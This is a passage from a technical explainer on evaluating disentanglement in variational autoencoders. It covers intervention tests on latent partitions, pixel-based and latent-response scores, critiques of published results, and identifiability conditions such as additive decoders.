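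3. Decode each mean code twice with the noise switched off and check that the two pictures are identical. Otherwise, hidden noise will contaminate every later comparison.
4. Measure the noise baseline for each image with 100 or more draws, and take the 95th percentile.
5. Traverse each dimension of the partition across the values it takes in the data. For an inactive dimension, use −3 to 3.
6. Replace the whole partition with blocks from other images' codes and, separately, with draws from the prior. If only the draws from the prior have an effect, suspect unfamiliar codes.
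7. Swap the partition between pairs of images that differ in known ways, and check whether the change goes in the direction of the other image.
8. Scale the partition by moderate factors, such as 0.5 and 2, if the results need to be comparable with earlier work. Don't rely on scaling alone for a null result.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 7 on the other partitions and on random groups of dimensions of the same size. If the random groups have equally distinct effects, the partitions are not responsible for them.
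10. Train the model again from several random seeds, along with a version that has no partitions, and repeat the tests.

About one draw in twenty will exceed the baseline by chance, so a partition counts as having an effect only if clearly more than 5% of its resampled blocks exceed the baseline. If a partition fails this test on every random image, that is good evidence that the decoder ignores it for the great majority of images. The test can still miss rare effects, since about 60% of random samples of 50 images would include none of the images affected by a dimension that matters for one image in a hundred.

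## How is the effect on the image measured?

Sheriff and Pai could judge by eye that a 9 had turned into a 4. But the eye misses faint changes, and it gives no number for comparing partitions or models. The simplest such number is the average squared pixel change. The researcher decodes the code before and after an intervention, subtracts one picture from the other, squares the difference at each pixel and takes the average:

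change = (1/P) × Σₚ (xₚ − x′ₚ)²

Here P is the number of pixels, and xₚ and x′ₚ are the brightness of pixel p before and after the intervention.

This score treats all pixels alike, so a faint change to the whole picture can score higher than a more important change to a few pixels. Suppose a table tennis picture measures 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If one partition shifts the brightness of all 4,096 pixels by 0.1, the squared changes add up to about 41. If another partition moves a white ball of 3 by 3 pixels across a black table, nine pixels change from white to black and nine from black to white, for a total of 18. The brightness partition scores more than twice as high, even though the ball's position matters more for following the game.

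The score also stops growing once the ball no longer overlaps its old position, so moving it by 3 pixels or by 30 gives the same score of 18.

### Effect strength in 90 trained models

Roy and colleagues used a pixel score to compare six kinds of VAE on five image datasets. They trained each combination from three random seeds, which makes 90 runs, and gave every model a ten-dimensional code. Their main measure is the causal effect strength (CES) of dimension i:

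CES(i) = E[‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²]

D is the decoder, z is an image's code, and z̃ᵢ is the same code with a new value in dimension i. The double bars and the square add up the squared pixel differences, and E averages over images. The new values come from the traversal from −3 to 3 described above. (Elsewhere the paper describes the measure as an L2 norm, which would be the square root of this sum. One pixel going from black to white scores 1.0 either way.)

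A second measure, intervention specificity, describes how concentrated the change is:

S(i) = 1 / (H(pᵢ) + ε)

Here pᵢ is pixel i's share of the total change, H is the entropy of those shares, and ε is a tiny number to prevent division by zero. With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 4,096 pixels has an entropy of ln 4,096, or 8.3, and a specificity of 0.12. The moving ball changes 18 pixels, and this change has an entropy of 2.9 and a specificity of 0.35.

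Specificity ignores the size of the change, which makes it unreliable for inactive dimensions. If only one pixel changes, even by a thousandth, the entropy is zero and the specificity is enormous. This happened with the VQ-VAE, whose output hardly responded to the sweep. It scored above 200,000 on dSprites, while the continuous models scored about 0.19.

Roy and his co-authors compared effect strength with the disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. To compute them, a researcher trains a simple model to predict each true factor, such as size or position, from the latent code, and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. The table below shows the disentanglement score, which is high when each dimension helps to predict only one factor.

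| Dataset | Images | Mean effect strength, standard VAE | Mean effect strength, β = 4 | DCI, standard VAE | DCI, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on black | 8.23 | 5.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | Coloured objects in a room | 22.85 | 18.84 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MPI3D | A robot arm with an object | 4.72 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | 15.86 | 14.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
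| SmallNORB | Grey photographs of toys | 3.40 | 2.37 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

DCI is missing for MPI3D because several runs gave infinite values. Another disentanglement score fell there, from 0.085 to 0.049.

Roy and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which a higher β suppresses some dimensions, which lowers the mean effect, and pushes the others to specialise, which raises DCI. They extend this conclusion to all five datasets, but their results support it on only two. On the other three, β = 4 lowered both effect strength and disentanglement.

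Even on dSprites, the correlation of −0.95 between the two measures is calculated from five architectures' averages, and it weakens to about −0.4 without the β-VAE. A sweep over β is better evidence. As β rose from 1 to 16, effect strength fell at every step, from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with a dip at β = 8. However, the sweep used one seed per setting, and in the main experiment DCI at β = 4 ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 across three seeds.

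The blur that comes with a high β could also explain part of the fall in effect strength, because moving a blurred shape changes the pixels less than moving a sharp one. A dimension could therefore control position as fully as it does at a lower β and still get a lower score.

#### The cut-off for an active dimension

The study counts a dimension as active if its effect strength exceeds 1.0. By that rule, the β-VAE used 8 of its 10 dimensions on MPI3D, 7 of 10 on SmallNORB and all 10 on the other datasets. Roy and colleagues take this to confirm that β = 4 had switched off dimensions the model needed.

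The cut-off of 1.0 is arbitrary, though. One β-VAE dimension on dSprites scored 1.06, so a cut-off of 1.1 would have made it inactive. The cut-off is also much stricter on some datasets than on others. For the standard VAE, it is 29% of the mean effect strength on SmallNORB but only 4% on 3DShapes, where the β-VAE's weakest dimension scored 9.70. MPI3D and SmallNORB have the lowest effect strengths of the five datasets for every continuous model, so a fixed cut-off would label the most dimensions "inactive" on those two anyway.

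The counts also conflict with other parts of the paper. According to the text, the β-VAE is the only continuous model that loses dimensions, but the standard VAE and FactorVAE each used only 9 of 10 on SmallNORB. On 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II is counted as using 10 of 10, but one of its runs had dead dimensions that broke the DCI calculation.

Pixel scores are not comparable across datasets because they depend on what the images show. A new wall colour in 3DShapes changes thousands of pixels, each with three colour values, while most of a dSprites image stays black however the shape changes. A cut-off based on each model's noise baseline, as in the test protocol above, would account for these differences.

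### Keeping the pixels separate

A single total also hides where the picture changed. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, avoid this with a method they call FVH-LT, for "feature variance heterogeneity via latent traversal". It produces a map of the image for each latent dimension:

1. Encode an image and draw a value for every dimension from the encoder's output.
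2. Move one dimension through a series of evenly spaced values, hold the others fixed and decode each code.
3. Calculate the variance of each pixel across the resulting pictures.
4. Repeat for many images and average the variances.

Pixels that respond strongly to the dimension appear bright on the map. If the decoder is roughly linear near the starting code, a pixel's variance is its squared slope times the variance of the values tried. For many evenly spaced values from −a to a, the variance of those values is close to a²/3. A pixel with a slope of 0.1 therefore has a variance of about 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 when a = 3. Doubling the range quadruples the pixel's variance, so two maps are comparable only if they use the same range. One range Lang and her co-authors recommend is a multiple of the encoder's noise, which gives an inactive dimension a much wider sweep than a precisely encoded one.

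On CelebA, one inactive dimension gave a completely dark map and no visible change in the example face. Other dimensions affected skin tone, hair or the direction of the head. On MNIST, one dimension turned a 3 into a 2 or an 8, and another turned a slanted 1 into a 3 while changing the slant. These models had no partitions, which is further evidence that changing the digit does not require them.

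#### Matching dimensions across runs

A reliable map should be similar across training runs, but latent dimensions are numbered arbitrarily. Dimension 1 in one run may have the same effect as dimension 3 in another, so averaging their maps by number would mix unrelated effects. Lang and colleagues therefore match the dimensions first. They use the KL terms to split each run's dimensions into an informative and an uninformative group, and choose the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference. They then correlate the reference run's maps with those of every other run, pair the two most similar dimensions, remove both, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.

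This greedy procedure can miss the best overall match. For example, dimension A of the reference run might correlate at 0.90 with dimension 1 of another run and at 0.89 with dimension 2, while B correlates at 0.88 with dimension 1 and at 0.10 with dimension 2. The procedure pairs A with 1 and leaves B without a good match, although pairing A with 2 and B with 1 would give both a strong correlation. It then pairs the leftover dimensions at random, which can blur the averaged maps. Studies using the method should report how many dimensions had a real match in each run, because a role that appears in only one run of ten is weak evidence about the architecture.

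The same paper summarizes the maps with a separation index between 0 and 1, which is higher when dimensions affect different pixels. The highest value on MNIST was 0.18. Low values are expected for images even if the dimensions have distinct roles, because a digit's slant and thickness both change the same strokes.

### Lighter or darker

Squared changes and variances discard the direction of an effect. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, kept it. Their average causal effect for pixel p, when they set dimension k to the value α, is

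ACE = E[xₚ | do(zₖ = α)] − baseline

The "do" marks an intervention, and E averages over the other dimensions. The baseline is the average of the first term over all values of α in the range. A positive result means this value of α makes the pixel lighter than the baseline.

This test was run on a β-VAE with β = 10, trained on MNIST. The model received the digit's class as a separate input and had ten continuous dimensions for everything else. With the class set to 8, each continuous dimension was varied from −3 to 3. Dimension 0 appeared to control the digit's rotation and dimension 6 its size. Varying the other eight made no visible difference to the decoded images.

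The partitions of Sheriff and Pai's MNIST model all changed which digit appeared, while these dimensions changed only the digit's style. The comparison is unfair because the continuous dimensions did not need to encode a class that the model already received.

Averaging images before comparing them can hide an effect. Suppose a pixel's value is a × b, and b is distributed symmetrically around zero. Setting a to 3 makes the pixel much lighter in some images and much darker in others, but the average stays at zero. Averaging the squared changes would detect this effect. Looking at individual images, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, can also reveal it.

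### Encoding the changed picture again

A different approach is to measure the change in the latent code instead of in the pixels. Leeb and colleagues take a random code, decode it, and run the picture through the encoder to obtain a new mean code. They then replace the value in dimension j of the original code with another random value, decode and encode again, and compare the two results. The latent response matrix records how much each dimension k responds:

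Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z̃ⱼ) − hₖ(z))²]

Here z̃ⱼ is the code with a new value in dimension j, and hₖ is dimension k of the mean code obtained by decoding a code and encoding the resulting image.

The factor of ½ scales the diagonal entries, where j = k, so that Mⱼⱼ = 1 if the encoder recovers both the old and new values exactly. These values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so their squared difference averages 1 + 1 = 2. If the encoder recovers only half of each value, Mⱼⱼ = 0.5. If the decoder ignores dimension j, the two pictures are identical and Mⱼⱼ = 0.

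This avoids the problem with the ball and the brightness. If each has its own dimension and the encoder can recover both from the image, both entries are near 1, no matter how many pixels change. But this method misses changes that the encoder does not detect. The pixels may have changed even when an entry is near 0, so pixel change is a useful second measurement.

In their 24-dimensional β-VAE, trained on 3DShapes with β = 4, eleven of the diagonal entries were between 0.7 and 1.0, and the other thirteen rounded to 0.0, so any cut-off from about 0.1 to 0.6 gives the same count.

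The off-diagonal entries show whether changing one dimension also shifts another. If Mⱼₖ and Mₖⱼ are both well above zero, the two dimensions probably encode something together. The pair that jointly encoded floor colour had entries of 0.2 in both directions. The shift can also occur in only one direction. Changing dimension 20, which controlled the object's size, shifted dimension 4 by 0.2, but changing dimension 4 did not shift dimension 20. Leeb and colleagues interpret this as a causal link from 20 to 4. The effect is modest, and the matrix cannot show whether the decoder altered the object's shape or the encoder encoded the larger object's shape incorrectly.

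To extend the formula to partitions, a researcher can replace all the values in partition A at once and average the squared responses over the dimensions of partition B. Small entries between different partitions would be evidence for the independence that Sheriff and Pai inferred from three pictures of a 9. However, the scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the codes roughly follow the prior, which may not be true for their model.

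#### The causal disentanglement score

The response matrix needs no labels, but it also doesn't identify what a dimension controls. If the true factors are known, Leeb and colleagues collect images that differ in only one factor c, such as wall colour, and take the new values for dimension j from the codes of those images. If dimension j has nothing to do with wall colour, its values barely differ across these images, so replacing one with another does nothing. The response, M\*, is then near zero. The causal disentanglement score (CDS) summarises these responses:

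CDS = Σⱼ max over c of M\*꜀ⱼ / Σ꜀ⱼ M\*꜀ⱼ

The numerator sums each dimension's strongest response, and the denominator sums all the responses. Suppose there are three factors and two dimensions, with responses of (1.0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.4, 0). The ratio is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. The lowest possible ratio with three factors is 1/3, so rescaling to run from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.73. The score does not drop when two dimensions share a factor, which suits properties that need several numbers.

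On 3DShapes, with 24 dimensions, the score rose from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.78 at β = 8. DCI scores were slightly lower, rising from 0.49 to 0.73. Leeb and his co-authors suspect that the DCI scores were too low because DCI measures correlation as well as control. In the example above, DCI attributed object size partly to dimension 4, but replacing that dimension's values with values from images that differed only in size had no effect on object size.

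But the causal score can be far too high for a model that has lost most of its dimensions. On the simpler version of MPI3D, the β = 8 model scored a perfect 1 but had a DCI of 0.13. Posterior collapse is probably the reason, since the β = 4 model had already shrunk to two active dimensions on the same data. A model with one active dimension that controls one factor scores 1 even if it captures none of the other six factors, so the score is of little use without the number of active dimensions.

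### Scores that change the factor instead

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that researchers define disentanglement in two opposite ways: either changing one dimension of the code should change one factor in the image, or changing one factor in the image should change one dimension of the code. Scores based on either definition may have "intervention" in their names, but those based on the second test only the encoder.

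The interventional robustness score (IRS) is an example. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, hold one factor fixed, change all the others and find the largest shift in a latent dimension. They average this worst case over the values of the fixed factor:

IRS = 1 − (worst shift with the factor fixed) / (worst shift with every factor free)

If a dimension encodes size, for instance, its value should not change when the object moves or rotates. Suppose the value shifts by at most 0.3 when size is fixed and by at most 1.5 when every factor varies. The score is then 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8.

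Looking at the worst case can reveal problems that don't show up in averages. In a model trained on simple shapes, one of the 50 dimensions ranked in the top 18% on a prediction score like DCI because it closely tracked the shape's size. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness because changing the shape's position or rotation could also shift its value considerably.

Inactive dimensions affect the overall scores too. The β-TCVAE variant had the highest robustness score of five models (0.72) but the lowest prediction score (0.16). Suter and colleagues attribute the low prediction score partly to the small number of active dimensions. The prediction score is a simple average over all ten dimensions, while their robustness score gives more weight to dimensions whose values vary more. An inactive dimension's robustness score is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of two tiny shifts.

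None of this shows whether the decoder uses the dimension. If the encoder records size perfectly in dimension 3 but the decoder reads it from dimension 5, then dimension 3 has an IRS of 1 even though changing it does not resize the object. DCI has the same limitation. These scores suit a user who wants to predict factors from the code, but measuring control over the image requires running the decoder.

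They also require labels for the true factors, and many become hard to interpret when those factors depend on one another. In Almudévar and Ortega's fruit example, a dimension that encodes only shape still carries information about colour, because most bananas are yellow. Similarly, the colours, camera angle and margins in the table tennis images largely depend on the game. A score based on prediction could therefore suggest that a partition encodes the margin when it encodes only the table's colour. Changing that partition and decoding the result would show which of the two it controls.

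## Does partitioning a code make its parts control different things?

Dividing a code into partitions does not by itself make them control different things, because mixing layers like those in Sheriff and Pai's model let any information end up in any partition. Giving them different roles requires something more, such as a decoder that limits how the partitions combine, or training data that shows which images share a feature.

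### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Suppose a VAE encodes the position x and the size s of a square in two dimensions, both standard normal and independent of each other. Now define a new code:

u = (x + s)/√2 and v = (x − s)/√2

This is a rotation, so u and v are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder could recover x = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2, then draw the same square as the first. In this second model, changing u alone both moves and resizes the square. Because the two models generate the same images equally often, no number of unlabelled images can show which code is "right".

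Locatello and colleagues' theorem, set out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extends this to any prior with two or more independent dimensions. For every such prior there are infinitely many remappings that leave the distribution of codes unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. This holds even for a uniform prior, which a plain rotation would alter. (One can convert each dimension to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back.)

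The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a separated code for every possible dataset from unlabelled images alone. A method could still succeed on a particular kind of image with a suitable model, because real images may have structure that the model can exploit. The theorem does not apply to methods that use labels or paired images.

The theorem compares only distributions of images. A VAE's loss also depends on the encoder's noise, which may favour x and s over u and v. But the noise cannot keep related factors in one partition, because the loss does not depend on how the dimensions are grouped.

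In practice, Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 models with six methods on eight datasets and found that random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. They could not reliably identify the models with well-separated codes without labels. Someone who trains ten partitioned VAEs and keeps the one whose partitions look neatest is therefore supplying supervision by eye.

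### The shortcut problem

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, studied an ordinary autoencoder, without a VAE's noise or KL term, that divides its code into two partitions. One should hold a car's viewpoint and the other the type of car. The training data are pairs of pictures that show the same car from different angles. The model has to rebuild each picture from its own viewpoint partition and the other picture's type partition:

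loss = |x₁ − D(v₁, c₂)|² + |x₂ − D(v₂, c₁)|²

Here v₁ and c₁ are the viewpoint and type partitions of picture x₁, and D is the decoder.

The partition c₂ contains no information about the angle of x₁, so the angle has to come from v₁. But nothing in the loss keeps the type of car out of v₁. If v₁ describes the whole picture, the decoder can reach a loss of zero without using c₂. Szabó and colleagues call this the shortcut problem. It becomes visible when the type partition comes from a sports car and the viewpoint partition from a van. The decoder should draw the sports car from the van's angle, but it draws the van instead.

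The test used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects, with about 3,000 training cars on a white background and 24 viewpoints spaced 15 degrees apart. The type partition always had 1,024 dimensions, while the viewpoint partition had 2, 16 or 128. The larger the viewpoint partition, the worse the model transferred the type of car. A two-dimensional partition could hold little besides the angle, so the decoder had to use the type partition as well. Keeping a partition small is therefore one remedy, but finding the right size takes trial and error.

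Their preferred remedy is an adversarial loss, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real pairs of pictures from fake ones. A real pair shows one car from two angles, while a fake pair contains a real picture and a hybrid, which the decoder makes from that picture's type partition and another car's viewpoint partition. If the decoder ignores the type partition, the hybrid shows the wrong car and the discriminator can easily reject it. With this loss, the transfers stayed good at all three sizes.

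Sheriff and Pai's table tennis model had no comparable safeguard. The five partitions other than the third contained 16 dimensions, which may have been enough for everything the model reproduced. A shortcut could therefore have left the third partition inactive even though the images contained much that the model did not encode.

### The reference ambiguity

Even when both partitions affect the image, copying one of them into another image's code can give the wrong result. Szabó and colleagues give an example with two cars, each seen equally often from every angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Suppose the encoder records the angle unchanged for car 1 but reverses its sign for car 0, so that 30 degrees becomes −30. The decoder can still reconstruct every image perfectly because the type partition identifies the car. But if a researcher copies the 30 from car 1 into the code of car 0, the decoder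 draws car 0 at −30 degrees. This problem is called "reference ambiguity" because the two cars' angles are encoded in different reference systems.

A traversal would not reveal this error, because each car would turn smoothly and remain the same car, so the viewpoint partition would appear to work. Revealing it requires a swap between different cars whose angles are known.

The adversarial loss does not help either, because the hybrid shows the right car at a plausible angle. Szabó and his co-authors proved that their training data, even if unlimited, permit this kind of error whenever at least two viewpoints are equally probable. They did not prove that training will produce it. In their experiments, the error did not occur with white backgrounds. It occurred when they placed the cars in front of random photographs, though the model still usually transferred the viewpoint correctly.

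### Testing whether two partitions interact

When a partition's effect depends on the values in another, changing one at a time gives an incomplete picture. A researcher can measure the dependence by decoding four codes. Let a and a′ be two settings of partition A, and b and b′ two settings of partition B, with everything else fixed. The interaction is

I = D(a′, b′) − D(a′, b) − D(a, b′) + D(a, b)

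If the effects add, changing both partitions has the same effect as the two separate changes combined, and I is zero at every pixel.

Suppose a pixel's value is 2a + 3b, and the test changes a from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3. The result is 13 − 7 − 11 + 5 = 0. If the pixel's value is a × b instead, the result is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, because the effect of a depends on b.

This formula also applies to Sheriff and Pai's claim that their MNIST partitions operate independently. Scaling either the first or the third partition unravelled the loop of the 9. If a pixel in that loop was white (1) in the original and black (0) in both altered pictures, then I = D(a′, b′) − 0 − 0 + 1. Since brightness cannot be negative, I is at least 1, so the effects of the two partitions do not add at any such pixel.

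Partitions can interact even when they have distinct roles. Suppose A controls an object's shape and B controls its brightness. Changing A makes the object cover a pixel that was black background, and changing B raises the object's brightness from 0.2 to 0.8. The interaction at that pixel is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, although each partition controls only one property. The test shows only whether the effects add, so the researcher still needs swaps or labels to find out what each partition controls.

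To test a whole model, the researcher can take a, a′, b and b′ from the codes of real images, average I² over many images and pixels, and compare that average with the average squared effect of changing one partition. Many decoders end with a function that squeezes every output between 0 and 1. That function can itself create an interaction, so repeating the test on its inputs is useful.

### Additive decoders

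Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders in which interactions are impossible. An additive decoder draws a separate image from each partition and adds the images together. With two partitions,

D(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

Putting this into the formula for I gives zero for every choice of values.

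Additivity alone does not separate the partitions. Suppose one pixel equals a and another equals b. A mixed code with u = a + b and v = a − b gives the same pixels as u/2 + v/2 and u/2 − v/2, which are also sums of separate effects. Curvature breaks the tie. If a pixel equals a², the mixed code has to produce

a² = (u + v)²/4 = u²/4 + uv/2 + v²/4

The term uv/2 depends on u and v together, so an additive decoder cannot produce this pixel from the mixed code. But such terms can cancel. For example, a pixel equal to a² + b² becomes (u² + v²)/2, which is additive. The proof therefore requires the pixels to depend on the code in enough different ways that any mixing leaves a term like uv/2 in at least one of them.

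Lachapelle and colleagues proved that an additive decoder recovers the true parts of the image under these conditions:

- The real images are themselves sums of separate parts, and the model's partitions have the same sizes as the groups of factors behind those parts.
- The model rebuilds the training images perfectly, with a smooth, invertible decoder and a continuous encoder.
- The true image-making process is "sufficiently nonlinear". Formally, the first and second derivatives of the separate images have to be linearly independent.
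- The training scenes form one connected range, so that gradual changes can lead from any scene to any other without leaving it.
- Within each partition, different values always give different images.

The nonlinearity condition requires at least ten pixel values for two balls with two coordinates each, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. The guarantee covers whole partitions, so a ball's horizontal and vertical position may still mix within its partition. The factors can be statistically dependent, which matters for images like the table tennis ones, where the game determines much else in the image.

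The experiments used autoencoders trained only to rebuild pictures of two balls. The score below, averaged over ten random starts, measures how well each learned partition matches the position of its ball. The maximum score is 100.

| How the balls move | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| In both directions, almost independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
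| In both directions, with one ball's position depending on the other's | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, so accurate images are weak evidence that the partitions have separate roles. For balls moving in both directions, the scoring method gave the ordinary decoder an advantage. That decoder has no partitions of its own, so Lachapelle and colleagues tried every way of pairing its four dimensions and kept the best score. A few bad runs accounted for most of the points the additive decoder lost.

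With a band of heights removed, the training scenes no longer formed one connected range, and the additive decoder's score fell to 69.5. In the median run, each dimension still followed one ball, but one dimension did not rise steadily with its ball's height, which the score penalises.

#### Why overlap is a problem

These datasets excluded every image in which one ball covered part of the other, because an additive decoder cannot produce such a scene. Suppose the background is black (0), ball A is white (1) and ball B is grey (0.5). At a pixel where B passes in front of A, the correct value is 0.5, but adding the separate images gives 1.5. The interaction is 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −1, and no choice of f₁ and f₂ can remove it.

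Table tennis images are full of such cases. A player stands in front of the table, the ball crosses the net, and a letterbox margin replaces whatever was behind it. An additive decoder would have to put all the overlapping things in one partition or draw them wrongly. Models designed to separate objects usually avoid this problem with masks, which set how much each partition contributes to each pixel. But a mask depends on several partitions, so the decoder is no longer additive and the proof no longer applies.

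### Conditions that allow some overlap

Several weaker conditions can also separate partitions. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the image, regardless of their statistical distribution, and compare four main types of independence.

| Type | Condition | Consequence for images of objects |
|---|---|---|
| D (disjoint) | No pixel responds to two factors | Excludes shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
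| H₂ (additive) | The effects of the factors add at every pixel | Allows transparency if colours add exactly, but generally excludes shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |
| M (mutual non-inclusion) | Sets of affected pixels may overlap, but neither contains the other | Allows shadows, reflections and partial occlusion, but fails if an object is visible only in a reflection |
| S (sparsity gap) | Mixing the factors always increases the number of links between latent directions and pixels | Allows large overlaps; with one latent dimension per object, it can fail only if objects share more than half of their affected pixels |

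Type D is the strictest and implies the other three. For each type, Matthes and colleagues proved that a model can recover the true factors, at least locally, if both the real image-making process and the learned decoder meet that type's condition. The proofs for types M and H₂ need additional assumptions.

The factors must also be irreducible, meaning that no factor splits into smaller independent ones. Suppose four balls never overlap and a designer wants balls 1 and 2 in the first partition and balls 3 and 4 in the second. A model that groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 satisfies the same condition. This is a problem for partition sizes chosen in advance, such as Sheriff and Pai's, because several unrelated small factors can fill a large partition in many ways.

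Training also has to push the decoder towards the condition. Matthes and colleagues tested a penalty called compositional contrast. For each pixel and each pair of partitions, it multiplies the strengths of the pixel's responses to the two partitions, then adds up all the products. A pixel with responses of 0.5 and 0.2 contributes 0.1, and a pixel that responds to only one partition contributes nothing. On artificial data with two, three or five partitions, the penalty worked well when the partitions shared few outputs. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

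Calculating those responses during training takes a lot of computation. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) describes a penalty that takes less, for transformer decoders in which each pixel distributes its attention over the partitions. For each pixel, the penalty multiplies the attention weights of every pair of partitions and adds up the products. A pixel with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two partitions contributes 0.25, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.09, and one with all its weight on a single partition contributes zero.

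These penalties suit partitions that should represent different objects, but they are much less suitable for style, because a digit's slant and thickness affect mostly the same pixels. Penalising that overlap could force the model to divide the digit into regions, with the top of a 9 in one partition and its stem in another.

### Assigning roles with pairs and labels

Training on paired images can assign a role to a partition without restricting the decoder. Feng and colleagues use pairs labelled by the attribute the two images share, and swap the partition for that attribute between them during training. If a pair shares only its colour, a colour partition that also held shape would carry the wrong shape into the other image.

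Szabó and colleagues' loss uses this swap for only one attribute, the type of car, so the viewpoint partition can still hold everything. Adding pairs of different cars at the same angle would solve both of their problems. After a swap, a viewpoint partition that held the whole picture would produce the wrong car, and a reversed scale would produce the wrong angle. But someone would have to match angles across different cars, which takes more work than photographing one car twice.

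Feng and colleagues reduce the labelling needed by also training on unlabelled pairs. The model swaps a randomly chosen partition between the codes of two images, decodes the two hybrids, encodes them again, swaps the partition back and is trained to recover the original images. Assigning roles to the partitions still requires the labelled pairs, because a decoder that ignores the swapped partition can easily meet this objective, since neither swap changes its output.

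*Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) describes a method that swaps partitions without labels. Part of its objective encourages each partition to stay the same when other attributes change, and a classification task discourages the shortcut of encoding everything in one partition. Users must still work out which attribute each partition holds after training.

Labels for single images can also shape a partition, but not always as the designer expects. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) added a small blue square to 90% of the blonde examples in a set of celebrity photographs. They trained a VAE on these photographs together with a classifier to recognise blonde hair. The classifier received only the first partition, while the decoder received both.

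Yang and colleagues then fixed the first partition and resampled the second from the prior. The faces and hair colours varied, but the blue square always remained. When they instead fixed the second partition and resampled the first, the face still resembled the original and kept its blonde hair, but the square did not reliably appear. The partition trained to predict hair colour had mainly encoded the square, a simpler clue. They wanted this result because it let them train a second classifier on the other partition to avoid relying on the square. For someone who wanted a hair-colour partition, it would have been a failure, and the classifier's accuracy on similar images might not have revealed it.

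### Assigning roles through the decoder's wiring

A designer can also control which outputs a partition reaches. Hsu and Glass (2018), in *Disentangling by Partitioning*, paired written digits with recordings of people saying the same digit. Their model, also called PVAE but unrelated to Sheriff and Pai's, has three partitions of 32 dimensions. One feeds both the image and speech decoders. The private speech partition feeds only the speech decoder, and the private image partition feeds only the image decoder and therefore cannot affect the sound.

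The KL term is lower when the model stores the digit's identity in the shared partition rather than in both private ones. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so storing the identity once adds 2.3 nats and storing it twice adds 4.6. But a digit's slant adds the same amount in the shared partition as in the private image partition, so the basic loss does not keep it out of the shared one. Hsu and Glass added another loss that makes the shared partition similar for a matching image and recording, and different for different digits. Their model identified digits with over 99% accuracy from either images or speech.

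With images alone, a model can feed partitions into the decoder at different layers. BigGAN, a large image generator that is not a VAE, splits its 128-dimensional code into six parts. The first enters at the bottom layer, and the others adjust the image's style at later stages. To see what the parts do, in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020) shifted or enlarged generated images in small steps and searched for codes that reproduced each step. They used these codes to estimate the direction in the latent space that controls each change.

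The directions for horizontal position, vertical position and size lay mainly in the first part of the code. The direction for vertical position also extended into a later part more than the other two did. Plumerault and colleagues suspect that the background causes this, since moving an object up or down also changes its position relative to the horizon.

This suggests that the layer where a partition enters helps determine its role, because early layers set the layout and later ones can only modify it. The study did not include a version of BigGAN that received the whole code at the first layer, so it can't show how much of the separation comes from where the partitions enter. In Sheriff and Pai's decoder, all partitions enter at the same layer, so they don't differ in this way.

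## When does a dimension count as inactive, and can it still hold information?

An inactive dimension stays at the prior for every image, but no trained encoder outputs exactly μ = 0 and σ = 1 every time, so researchers need a rule for how close a dimension must be to count as inactive. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the field had no consistent definition or measure of posterior collapse. The common rules nearly always agree when a model has a clear group of inactive dimensions, but they can disagree about dimensions that matter for only a few images. A dimension can also be inactive by all of these rules and still reveal which object is in the picture.

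### Three rules and three invented dimensions

The most widely used rule comes from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, by Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015). They reasoned that if a dimension encodes something useful, its mean μ should change from image to image, so they count a dimension as active if the variance of its means across the dataset is above 0.01. In their trained models, the variances fell into two widely separated groups, and their removal test from the third section showed that the models did not need the dimensions below the cut-off. The exact cut-off is arbitrary, though, and Clapham and colleagues mention a paper that uses 0.02.

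In their main results, Lucas and colleagues count a dimension as inactive if its KL term is below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images.

Bonheme and Grzes also separate active from mixed dimensions. They start from the "polarized regime" that Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, define, in which a VAE fills some dimensions with noise and encodes the others very precisely. For a single image, a dimension is inactive if μ is near 0 and σ² is near 1, and active if σ² is far below 1. Over a whole dataset, it is mixed if it is active for some images and inactive for others. Their working rule uses only σ²:

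- **Inactive:** σ² averages between 0.9 and 1.1, and its variance across images is at most 0.1.
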